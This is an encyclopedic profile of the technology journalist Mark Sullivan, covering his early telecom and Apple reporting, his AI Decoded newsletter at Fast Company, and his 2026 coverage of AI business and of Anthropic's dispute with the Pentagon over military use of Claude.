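# Mark Sullivan, technology journalist: career and coverage of AI at Fast Company

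## From PCWorld and VentureBeat to covering AI at Fast Company

Mark Sullivan is a technology journalist and senior writer at the American business magazine Fast Company, where they cover artificial intelligence, other emerging technology and tech policy. They also write AI Decoded, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter. Several other writers share the name. This Sullivan has written about technology for roughly two decades, for much of that time covering phones, wireless networks and Apple.

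Alan Webber and Bill Taylor, two former editors of Harvard Business Review, launched Fast Company in November 1995 to follow how companies change and compete, according to the publication's own account. Its readers are more likely to buy AI products, or invest in the firms that make them, than to build AI themselves. A reporter writing for them has to explain what AI labs are doing. These are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The reporter also has to explain AI risk, the possible harm from AI, which ranges from misuse and accidents to loss of human control. Few of these readers can check a lab's claims on either subject, so they rely heavily on how the reporter handles information from companies and anonymous sources. Sullivan had years of practice handling such information before AI became his main subject.

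### The career in order

A hiring notice on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, gives the most detailed account of Sullivan's early jobs. Sullivan worked at Light Reading, a telecommunications trade publication, and then spent nearly seven years as a senior editor at PCWorld and its sister site TechHive. Sullivan next covered Apple and health technology for 21 months at the technology news site VentureBeat before joining Fast Company as a senior writer. The notice also lists degrees from Creighton University and Northwestern University.

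The notice is undated, but a short biography of Sullivan puts the move in January 2016. The biography appears beneath Fast Company's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI*, an issue of AI Decoded about events of early June 2024. Counting back from January 2016, and assuming no gaps between jobs, gives estimated start dates of around April 2014 at VentureBeat and mid-2007 at PCWorld. Light Reading would come before that. These estimates fit the dated work described below.

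Three accounts of the career exist, and they do not quite match.

| Account | Earlier employers or outlets | Beat (the subject a journalist covers regularly) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking Biz News hiring notice | Light Reading, PCWorld and TechHive, VentureBeat | At Fast Company: "major consumer hardware and software companies" |
| VentureBeat biography | Light Reading, CNET, Wired, PCWorld | Digital health, mobile tech, Apple |
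| Fast Company biography | VentureBeat, Light Reading, CNET, Wired, PCWorld | Emerging tech, AI, tech policy |

Only the two biographies mention CNET and Wired, which need not contradict the notice. Both biographies list places Sullivan "wrote for", which could include freelance articles, while the notice may list only staff jobs. Neither biography gives a job title or date for CNET or Wired, so it is safer to say that they published Sullivan's work than that Sullivan held jobs there.

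According to the VentureBeat biography, Sullivan had by then been writing about technology for about ten years, which puts the start around 2004 or 2005, and had discussed it on CNN, Fox Business and Al Jazeera America. Sullivan also states there that they hold no financial positions in the companies they write about.

### Speed tests and Apple scoops

At PCWorld, Sullivan was the editor who explained mobile networks. MacTech's *'PC World' completes 13-city test of 3G wireless performance* describes a test from the winter of 2009–10, when American carriers were competing over 3G, the third generation of mobile data service. PCWorld's testing partner, Novarum, went to 20 locations in each of 13 cities and ran more than 10,000 tests on laptops and smartphones.

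In the new tests, AT&T's downloads were 67% faster than those of any other national carrier, and testers got a usable connection in 94% of attempts, up from 68%. iPhone users in New York and San Francisco had been complaining loudly about the network, and AT&T had earned PCWorld's lowest scores for speed and reliability the previous spring. Sullivan said the network had undergone "a drastic makeover" in eight months. The results also suggested that Verizon, the best performer of the previous spring, might be having more trouble keeping up with demand, as its download speeds had slipped by 8% on average.

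A year later, every big carrier was claiming on television to be the fastest, and PCWorld ran the tests again, this time including 4G. PCWorld's March 2011 announcement of the results calls Sullivan the magazine's "resident 4G expert". Average download speeds across the four largest carriers had risen from about 1 megabit per second to about 3.5, but the ranking depended on the device. T-Mobile's smartphones tested fastest, about 42% ahead of the runner-up. Verizon's new 4G network did very well with laptop modems, but most Verizon customers still used the older 3G network, which the smartphone tests suggested might be getting slower.

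Sullivan's work at VentureBeat was less about measuring things. Some of it covered health technology, and *How Apple HealthKit Could Bring a Cultural Shift Around Health* is a fair example. HealthKit is Apple's software for pooling health data from different apps and devices. The article, written before the Apple Watch went on sale, opens with Sullivan's view that a consumer health revolution is under way but has so far been "pretty boring", mostly step counters and fitness apps. Sullivan predicts that more interesting apps will start to appear midway through 2015.

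The evidence for that prediction comes largely from people in the business. Malay Gandhi of Rock Health, an accelerator for health startups, explained that HealthKit would let developers combine clinical records with data patients collect on their own devices. Arturo Devesa, chief executive of the health AI company MedWhat, compared HealthKit's effect on healthcare to the iPod's effect on music. Both men worked in an industry that stood to gain if HealthKit succeeded, and the opening of the article includes no sceptics. The article is also an early mention of an AI company in Sullivan's work, although Devesa was commenting on Apple and MedWhat was not the subject.

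Sullivan's other main subject was unreleased Apple products, which he covered using anonymous sources, with uneven results. In July 2014 VentureBeat reported that Apple was working with the Swiss watchmaker Swatch on a line of smartwatches. Swatch denied it almost at once. MacRumors' *Swatch Denies Report It Is Working With Apple on iWatch Wearable* (2014) reports that the company told Reuters the story was "unfounded" and that Swatch supplied Apple only with circuitry and other small components.

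A VentureBeat report the following month described the modem in the coming iPhone 6 as capable of 300 megabits per second. MacRumors' *iPhone 6 Said to Feature Faster Qualcomm MDM9625 LTE Modem* (2014) soon pointed to a different part with half that speed, and called the VentureBeat report "detailed yet sketchy". MacRumors (2016) later reviewed Sullivan's Apple reporting and listed the iPhone 6 modem as a correct prediction. This seems to conflict with the site's 2014 coverage, so the credit is probably undeserved. The 2016 article also says the Swatch story turned out to be untrue and calls Sullivan's record "mixed".

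One of Sullivan's first stories at Fast Company prompted MacRumors to look back. On 7 January 2016, Sullivan reported, from a single source with knowledge of Apple's plans, that the iPhone 7 would have no headphone jack. The phone would also be noticeably thinner, and very likely waterproof and able to charge wirelessly. Apple would probably sell noise-cancelling earphones for the Lightning port separately rather than include them with the phone.

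A Japanese site, Mac Otakara, had published the claim about the jack first, and MacRumors pointed out that a supply-chain rumour had already backed it up. In *Fast Company Report on Apple Dropping 3.5mm Audio Jack in Next iPhone* (2016), John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, found that claim believable but attacked much of the rest of Sullivan's report. He called it "madness" to think that Apple would ship the phone without earphones that fit it. He also noted that Sullivan had cited another outlet as saying that Apple might include an adapter for older headphones, when that outlet had written only about adapters from other manufacturers. Gruber brought up the Swatch story as well, and said the misreading left little reason to trust Sullivan's judgment about anonymous sources.

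Apple announced the iPhone 7 that September without a headphone jack, and MacRumors' *Removal of iPhone 7 Headphone Jack Was Essential for Water Resistance* (2016) gives the company's reasons. The central claim and the one about water were therefore right. However, the phone did not charge wirelessly, and Apple included Lightning earphones in the box, as Gruber had expected. It also included an adapter, which Gruber had said did not sound like Apple.

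The next big Apple story came on 8 February 2017, when Fast Company reported that a tenth-anniversary iPhone would probably cost more than $1,000. MacRumors' *The 2017 iPhone Could Cost Upwards of $1,000* (2017) called the figure plausible, since the most expensive iPhone 7 Plus already cost $969. Pressman (2017), in *How Much Would You Pay For the New iPhone?*, names Sullivan as the writer and recalls that the idea had seemed "a little preposterous" but had gained credibility by the summer. Apple unveiled the iPhone X in September at about $1,000, the figure in the headline of Choi and Cianciolo's *Apple Is Really Good at Making You Think $1,000 Isn't That Much* (2017).

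Of the four stories, one was wrong, one was doubtful and two were right on the main point. That is a respectable result for reporting on a secretive company, but it is also a reason to check how much Sullivan's later stories on the AI labs rely on any one anonymous source.

### When the beat became AI

Apple was clearly part of Sullivan's beat in the hiring notice. His beat changed sometime after February 2017, but the notice and the biographies don't give a date.

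Fast Company was writing about AI products well before the boom. In December 2019 Amazon introduced DeepComposer, a $99 music keyboard connected to AI models that improvise around a tune the user plays. One model composes notes while another assesses them and steers the first towards a chosen genre. TechRadar's *Amazon's new AI keyboard could compose hit pop songs in the future* mentions that Fast Company tried the keyboard and was not very impressed by the music. TechRadar does not name the Fast Company writer, so this is evidence of the magazine's interest in AI and only possibly of Sullivan's.

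OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the management of AI labs was front-page business news. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lost his job in November 2023 and got it back about two weeks later. Metz (2023) covered the episode for Bloomberg in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. By the following spring, Sullivan was writing about AI companies at length. *The Perplexity Effect* (Sullivan, 2024), a feature in the magazine's Spring 2024 issue, profiles Perplexity, a startup that answers search queries in prose. Sullivan begins with a small product test. He looks up the company on Google and gets an endless scroll of links, then asks Perplexity a similar question and gets a short, orderly overview with a few sources. The approach would have suited PCWorld, although one query is much weaker evidence than 10,000 network measurements.

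In a June 2024 issue of AI Decoded, Sullivan says they have been writing "for months" about concerns that OpenAI cared more about releasing products than about making them safe. So AI risk was a regular subject for Sullivan by early 2024 at the latest. The biography under that issue lists emerging tech, AI and tech policy, though the website may have updated it since the issue was published.

Sullivan's focus shifted to AI sometime between his 2017 iPhone price story and his 2024 Perplexity feature, a gap in which no articles have both a date and a confirmed byline. The shift may have been gradual, since a reporter assigned to the big consumer technology companies in 2016 would have encountered AI more and more often, and his biography reads as if AI was added to a wider beat. But his near-total concentration on AI appears only after ChatGPT.

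The aggregator site QOSHE lists 50 articles that Sullivan wrote for Fast Company from 12 November 2025 to the middle of March 2026, or nearly three a week. Judging by the headlines, 45 are about AI or the companies that supply its chips and computing power. Of the other five, two are about Apple's removal of apps that track American immigration agents, and one is about technology executives' statements on those agents' operations in Minnesota. The last two cover the Trump administration's purchases of shares in private companies and Jeffrey Epstein's influence on technology research.

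Sullivan's AI coverage also still includes Apple. In December 2025 he wrote about the company's AI chief facing the consequences of its stalled progress, and in January 2026 about how its late start in AI might become a strength. Another January headline quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, saying that Meta "fudged a little bit" when it tested its Llama 4 model on benchmarks. Companies use results from these standard tests to advertise their models, as companies used download speeds in advertising fifteen years earlier.

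The latest dated article on the QOSHE list is from 12 March 2026, with one newer piece above it. This is the most recent firm evidence that Sullivan was writing for Fast Company, and it does not show whether they still held the post at the end of the year.

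## The AI Decoded newsletter and coverage of AI companies

Fast Company was publishing AI Decoded by June 2024, though its exact start date is unclear. Each weekly issue goes out by email and also runs on the magazine's website as an ordinary article, under a headline that describes only the opening item.

Sullivan usually opens AI Decoded with an essay of several paragraphs, often opinionated, and follows it with shorter items. The June 2024 issue covers former OpenAI researchers who had complained about safety, Elon Musk's purchases of Nvidia chips, and whether generative AI was paying off for the companies that had bought it. The short items tend to be plain news. In one from *Don't get too used to 'subsidized' chatbot costs* (19 March 2026), Sullivan reports that MiniMax, a Chinese startup, says its new model helped to build itself by testing itself and diagnosing its own weaknesses.

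The magazine also promotes AI Decoded in other articles. Fast Company's *5 AI newsletters to make you sound smart, fast* recommends several rival newsletters and adds, in brackets, that an editor wanted readers to know about Sullivan's.

### The issue of 19 February 2026

Fast Company's *AI's biggest problem isn't intelligence. It's implementation* is a typical issue of the newsletter from early 2026. The opening essay is about when AI will start to pay off for ordinary companies. Sullivan argues that this depends more on how quickly large organisations can fit the models into everyday work than on how clever the models are.

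Most of the evidence comes from two studies. A 2025 MIT study found that 95% of large companies had seen no measurable effect on profit and loss, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on generative AI. In a Wharton School study, three out of four business leaders reported positive returns and 88% planned to spend more. Sullivan calls the Wharton picture "somewhat rosier", but the studies measured different things. Both findings could be true, because a manager can sincerely report a good return that never shows up in the accounts.

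The MIT researchers blamed the slow adaptation of people and processes rather than the tools, and Sullivan bases his argument on that explanation. The essay also cites "other studies" without naming them. Some found that workers lose time correcting AI tools early on, and others found that workers in AI-heavy companies get more done and then take on more work. Sullivan suspects that older, less technical companies are stuck running pilot projects, and it is fair to present this as a suspicion because the essay offers no data for it.

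The next item makes the essay harder to accept. It covers the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that tests AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) on projects of the kind companies send to remote contractors, such as video animation and product design. Some of the projects would take a person more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. In tests from late 2025, the best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed 3.5% of the projects. Office culture can't explain that result, because the agents weren't working in an office. Sullivan says the test may temper the industry's bolder claims, but he doesn't connect it to the essay. The two are compatible, since a tool may be useful to an employee long before it can finish a large project alone, but the headline's claim that intelligence isn't the biggest problem still looks too strong for early 2026.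 The score dated quickly, as Anthropic had already released a newer model when the issue came out.

The third item is about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

Sullivan had given a different explanation in 2024. In that year's June issue, he cited a Boston Consulting survey in which the share of executives who said their companies had implemented AI "with impact" fell from 37% in 2022 to 10% in 2024. He wrote that part of the problem was "the technology itself", because models made things up and couldn't keep learning after training, and companies were still struggling to connect them to reliable data. By 2026 his explanation had shifted to people and culture. The change is reasonable because the models had improved a great deal, but the later essay doesn't mention his earlier view.

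Later events in 2026 mostly supported the implementation argument. According to South China Morning Post's *Firms spent heavily on AI. Now rising costs are outpacing its value*, Uber's chief operating officer saw no noticeable increase in productivity from the AI spending. In October, Fortune (2026) ran a headline in which Anthropic called human attention the bottleneck. This problem differs slightly from slow corporate change, but both are human limits on a capable tool. Mills (2026), in *The hidden work (and sweat) powering AI productivity*, featured research by the software company Atlassian on the work employees do behind AI's productivity gains.

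Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. Atlassian sells workplace software, and the same Newsweek newsletter promotes a video series presented by Cognizant, a consulting firm that helps companies implement such systems. Such firms benefit if customers believe that implementation is the hard part. Another Fortune headline from October presented an "AI productivity boom" as established, so at least some companies were past the stage Sullivan described.

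### Launch reports, interviews and access

Much of Sullivan's other work takes a few recurring forms. The most formulaic is the model-launch report, which gives benchmark scores, the company's description of the model, and details of who can use it.

Fast Company's *With new Opus 4.5 model*, from 25 November 2025, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored over 80% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, taking the lead from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 76.2% a week earlier. Scott White, who leads the Claude product, told Sullivan that the model had also beaten every human on the take-home test that Anthropic gives to engineering applicants. This claim is the company's own account of a private test.

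On 12 December, Sullivan wrote in Fast Company's *OpenAI is clapping back at Google's Gemini 3 with a new GPT-5.2* that the new model "looks like a winner" from its scores. It scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 43.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but led by only half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Sullivan briefly says that readers should combine benchmarks with real-world use, but his article includes none. Its examples of what the model can do come from OpenAI, as does GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks on which OpenAI says the model performed at expert level.

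The bigger omission is Claude. The GPT-5.2 report compares OpenAI's model only with Google's, although Sullivan had reported seventeen days earlier that Anthropic's model led in coding. Readers couldn't use the earlier article to compare the OpenAI and Anthropic models either, because SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro are different tests. Launch reports also go out of date quickly. On 19 November, a Sullivan headline suggested that Gemini 3 might be the moment Google pulled away, but within 23 days Sullivan had written favourably about two challengers.

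Interviews give people at the companies more room to explain themselves, as in the question-and-answer piece of 22 January 2026 with Amanda Askell, lead author of the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values. Access reports go further, combining several interviews with figures that the company supplies. *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex*, published on 27 February 2026, covers OpenAI's coding agent and includes interviews with Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the Codex group, product manager Alex Embiricos and research scientist Amelia Glaese. OpenAI said that weekly users had tripled since the start of the year, to more than a million, and that usage measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process, had grown fivefold.

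The access did produce some useful explanations. Sottiaux says models are so good at programming because a computer can check the solutions to a great many programming problems, which lets developers measure and improve a model's performance. Embiricos explains that OpenAI gave Codex a friendlier mode because beginners may not want the blunt manner that suits professionals. Sullivan also reports users' complaints that the new model loses focus on long tasks, gets stuck in loops and invents plausible code that doesn't work, but he warns that these accounts are anecdotal.

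Everyone Sullivan interviewed worked for OpenAI. The only other person quoted is Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who compared Codex and Claude Code on a podcast, and Sullivan discloses that OpenAI has since hired him. The narrow sourcing matters most at the end, where Sullivan raises the "glaring question" of what coding agents will do to the jobs of young engineers. Only Sottiaux answers, talking about inexperienced engineers coming up with new ideas, and the article ends without a response from a young engineer or a labour economist.

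The access wasn't exclusive either. That month, the technology publication Every reported the same fivefold growth and million users alongside its own conversation with Sottiaux. Five days after Sullivan's article, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) gave a higher figure and featured the same executive. Kahn's opening sentence also says that controversy over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon had derailed the company's message about Codex and led some consumers to boycott ChatGPT. Sullivan covered that controversy too, in a 5 March article whose headline says the deal "once again calls Sam Altman's credibility into question". Access to OpenAI's staff evidently didn't stop Sullivan from criticising its chief executive a week later, but the criticism appeared in a separate article from the one that drew on that access.

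Sullivan also covered Steinberger in a list of quotations, the lightest of his formats. Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents with far more autonomy than the big companies allow. For *These 6 quotes from OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger*, published on 18 February 2026, Sullivan listened to a three-hour interview by the podcaster Lex Fridman, picked out six passages and added a little context to each. In one, Steinberger says that people who don't understand OpenClaw's security risks should wait before installing it, but that they installed it anyway. The format takes little work and depends on another interviewer's questions, but Sullivan is open about the source and includes Steinberger's warnings as well as OpenClaw's promise.

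### What fifty headlines cover

QOSHE's list of 50 Sullivan articles gives a rough idea of what he focused on between 12 November 2025 and 19 March 2026. The count below uses only the headlines. A headline counts for a company if it contains the name of the company or one of its products. It counts for risk, regulation or military use if its main subject is a harm from AI, a law or government rule about AI, or a dispute or deal with the Pentagon.

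| Headline concerns | Number out of 50 | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic or Claude | 9 | One in November, eight from mid-January |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, GPT or Codex | 9 | Spread from December to March |
| Nvidia | 7 | All between 12 November and 11 December |
| Risk, regulation or military use | 9 | One in November, eight from late January |

The three companies appear in exactly half of the headlines, and no headline names more than one of them. Four headlines name Google or its Gemini models, and two of those also name OpenAI. Nine headlines concern risk, regulation or military use, and five of those also name Anthropic or OpenAI. The count of nine is the least certain, because a looser rule would add as many as five more, including the Askell interview and two articles on Nvidia's dealings with Washington.

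In a single month, Sullivan covered Nvidia's healthcare plans, its rivals, SoftBank's sale of its Nvidia shares and the Nvidia chief executive's dismissal of talk of a bubble. Nvidia then stopped appearing in his headlines. Anthropic largely took its place, first with new products and then with the Pentagon dispute. Sullivan seems to have followed the news rather than a fixed list of companies.

The table draws on one aggregator's list covering four months, and editors may have written the headlines. Headlines also leave out the shorter newsletter items, so the February issue on implementation adds nothing to the counts, although a third of its items concern the Pentagon. The counts measure how much attention a subject received, not whether Sullivan approved of it.

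### CoreWeave and the price of chatbots

In his more opinionated business articles, Sullivan asks whether the AI boom can pay for itself. *Is CoreWeave the AI boom's canary in a coal mine?* (Fast Company, 10 December 2025) covers a company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 8% in a day after it announced plans to borrow another $2 billion, soon raised to $2.25 billion, for data centres. It had already raised about $14 billion that year, and its interest costs had reached $311 million in one quarter. Sullivan reads the fall as a sign that investors increasingly doubt the boom.

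CoreWeave's debts are good evidence that the company was exposed, but its share price is weaker evidence about the whole industry. CoreWeave was selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares, and share prices often fall on such news because existing owners expect to own a smaller part of the company. Lenders also accepted only 1.75% interest, with the option to convert, and CoreWeave increased the offering the next day, which doesn't suggest that funding was becoming scarce. Sullivan partly concedes the point by calling the stock "an especially twitchy meter".

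Later that month, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, answered critics who had described the industry's finances as a circular economy, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. In *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave's CEO sees a 'violent change'*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that Intrator instead saw a violent change throughout the supply chain. Ten months later, Fortune still called CoreWeave "loss-making" in a headline that offered an investor's account of how it would "claw its way out". Sullivan was right to worry about the company, but its losses alone can't show whether other companies will have similar troubles.

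In the issue of 19 March 2026, Sullivan argued that subscriptions and other fees fall well short of the AI labs' costs, that investors make up the difference for now, and that prices will "almost certainly" rise once those investors want returns. He compared the labs to Uber, which used venture capital to keep fares low in the early 2010s and raised them by 50% to 80% between about 2018 and 2022. Some of the same investors, he pointed out, including Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital, now back OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that people would hand over more and more of their thinking to a cheap service and then find that they depended on it.

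Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) had made the same comparison a week earlier, with both Uber and Amazon. Axios also reported that new models were generally getting faster and cheaper, a complication that Sullivan's essay leaves out. A lab's power to raise prices depends on whether customers can easily go elsewhere, not on whether it shares investors with Uber.

Sullivan gives figures for Uber's fares but none for what a lab spends on answering a query. Ed Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic quoted by Tedium (2026) in April, complained that nobody writing about AI in the mainstream media understands what these services cost. The missing figures leave Sullivan's essay open to that criticism, though Zitron was speaking generally and didn't name him in the quoted passage. Sullivan did at least tell readers that the prices were subsidised.

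Sullivan's latest known article is this March issue, and the events that followed at first supported its prediction. GitHub announced that it would charge for its coding assistant, Copilot, based on use. In May, Fortune's *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget* (2026) reported that Uber, Sullivan's example of a company that hooked customers with low prices, had spent its AI budget for the year in four months.

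By August, however, Uber's weekly requests to AI agents had grown 9.4 times since February while its total spending had held steady since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). Its cost per thousand requests on the same model had fallen by nearly 34% from the April peak. Other customers did switch to cheaper models, and Landymore's *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (2026) reported that spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off as cheaper models proved good enough. In a September headline, Fortune (2026) said that "price wars" were heating up.

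Sullivan had also written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be profitable "for some time". Two months later, Anthropic was nearing its first quarterly profit, according to a Reuters headline in SmarterX's podcast notes, even as it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

Sullivan's prediction was right about many companies' bills but is, so far, doubtful about prices. Heavy users paid more because they used far more AI and because metered fees replaced flat ones, while competition lowered the price of a given amount of work. Sullivan set no deadline, and Uber took years to raise its fares, so a general increase could still come. It would have to survive competition from cheaper Chinese models, which were winning users by September. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were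 still making ten times more revenue.

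## Reporting on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Between 26 February and 11 March 2026, Sullivan wrote four articles about Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its Claude models without restrictions. The first contains Sullivan's own argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

### The dispute

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts and describes these guardrails as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't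 see directly how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the afternoon of the 27th to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work and other government business. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

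Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The company received formal notice on 4 March and sued in two courts on 9 March.

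Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California threw out one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explained that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. The removal was already well under way when *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration two weeks before the appeals ruling.

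On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### The weapons argument of 26 February

Sullivan's first article on the dispute was an AI Decoded essay, Fast Company's *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (2026), which came out the day before the deadline. It reports the contract terms, Hegseth's demand and the threats, and then makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

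1. Government officials agreed to Anthropic's limits, so Hegseth is trying to change the terms after the fact and Amodei has a strong case for refusing.
2. The limits are also justified. Amodei had said in an interview that the military relies on human judgment to avoid violating people's constitutional rights, and that if AI makes the decisions, no human will be there to object. Sullivan writes that "Amodei is right" and calls the company's stand "laudable".
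3. The military is moving the other way. For years it talked about keeping a "human in the loop", often a lawyer who rules on whether an attack is allowed. The Pentagon now talks more about weapons that handle more of the "kill chain", the communications and decisions that lead to a target's destruction.
4. Cyberwar, hypersonic missiles and drone swarms shorten response times, and may eventually leave no time for human review.
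5. The United States may therefore have to take humans out of these decisions to keep up with its adversaries, in which case Anthropic's position may not survive.

The court record mostly supports the point about the contract. The two limits were in the Pentagon's terms throughout, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. But Hegseth's demand grew out of talks about a new deployment, and a customer can reasonably ask for different terms in a new deal. Sullivan also writes that Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply models with "no guardrails", which makes the demand sound broader than it was, since the dispute was over terms of use rather than removing Claude's safety training.

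The rest of the argument is a forecast, which Sullivan hedges ("may eventually", "increasingly"). It is consistent with the praise for Amodei, since a development can be both bad and likely. But the forecast is no reason to think that Anthropic should have signed, because pressure to automate doesn't show that automation is lawful, reliable or wise.

The Dorf on Law blog post *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would currently do so little to minimise civilian casualties that using them would likely violate international law. If so, a contract for "all lawful uses" would arguably exclude them anyway, although Anthropic would be relying on the Pentagon's reading of the law. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds that such weapons would have difficulty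 telling civilians from combatants and that their opacity would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The organisation isn't neutral, having long opposed these weapons, but fighting wars faster would not solve either problem.

Reliability is Amodei's own main objection, and he and Sullivan differ little on this point. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as Sullivan's essay, accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) But Amodei argues that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run such weapons and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist yet. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept.

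So the two largely agree about where war may be heading. Amodei's published position is about present systems, and better systems with proper oversight could satisfy it, so "out of step with modern war" describes it poorly. They still disagree about when the technology will be good enough and who gets to decide that. The surveillance limit is unaffected, because responding to a missile launch within seconds doesn't require compiling profiles of American citizens.

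The argument Sullivan endorses, that a human can object, is harder to answer with better engineering, because even a perfectly reliable weapon would carry out an unlawful order. If Amodei is right about that, removing people from the decision makes the problem worse, and the essay moves on to the speed of war too quickly.

It is also unclear whether giving in to the pressure is wise. If America automates because China might, China has the same reason to automate, and both could end up with weapons that neither trusts, which is a reason to seek agreed limits. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) calls human involvement one of the few widely shared principles for military AI, and that principle has guided a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons. Someone on Sullivan's side could fairly reply that the principle offers no defense against a drone swarm.

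Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the best reply on that side in a podcast interview covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Michael imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might be unable to make out the target by eye, while an automatic counterattack in space would carry little risk. He also described a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. In cases like these, insisting on a human decision could lead to deaths without protecting anyone. It is fairer to compare an automatic system with what a person could do in 90 seconds than with careful human judgment.

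Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and a drone swarm, but he rejected them because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. His objection is serious because a military that plans decades ahead can't easily build its systems around a supplier whose permission it must seek for each new weapon.

Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account, but if he is right about the exceptions, the company had already conceded the examples that best fit Sullivan's argument. The case for speed is strong for missile defence and much weaker for a weapon that targets people in a city, where there are far more civilians and often more time. Michael's planning problem is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition, but it doesn't establish that the Pentagon needed to punish Anthropic.

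### Claude in the app stores

Sullivan's article of 3 March covered consumers' reaction. Fast Company's South African edition published a matching text without a byline, titled *This App Just Shot to #1* (2026). It reports that Claude had become the top free app in Apple's store and then in Google's. It dates the Apple ranking to "Sunday, February 28", but that day was a Saturday, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) states.

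The article argues that the public had largely sided with Anthropic. Its best evidence is a Morning Consult survey of 2,000 American adults, in which more than half thought the government had gone too far and two-thirds said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their AI products. Nearly four-fifths wanted humans to make the final decision to use deadly force, which suggests that the change Sullivan had forecast five days earlier would be unpopular.

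The business figures are less convincing as evidence of support. Anthropic said free users had grown by 60% since the start of the year and paid subscriptions had more than doubled, but that period includes several weeks before the ultimatum. The article gives other reasons for growth, including a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked the arrival of ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also added a memory feature to the free version and made it easier to import information from rival chatbots. The jump to first place, a day after the blacklisting, is easier to attribute to the dispute.

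The article also says that OpenAI's Pentagon deal did not appear to have hurt it with consumers. That was premature, as Axios had already noted calls on social media to drop ChatGPT, and Kahn's Fortune article soon described a boycott by some users.

### Sam Altman's credibility

Two days later Sullivan covered that deal in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal once again calls Sam Altman's credibility into question* (Fast Company, 2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly supported Anthropic on Friday 27 February. According to Sullivan, Altman had by then reportedly been talking to the Pentagon for two days about a contract that would let OpenAI replace Anthropic in classified work. Sullivan writes that the deal was announced the day after Anthropic's deadline, but Fortune (2026) dates the announcement to that Friday, hours after the blacklisting.

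Altman said the contract guaranteed that the Pentagon wouldn't use OpenAI's models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sullivan found it odd that OpenAI's lawyers had won this guarantee so quickly when Anthropic's had failed to in weeks of negotiation. He concluded that events "strongly" suggest that OpenAI accepted the same sort of non-binding language the Pentagon had offered Anthropic at the last minute.

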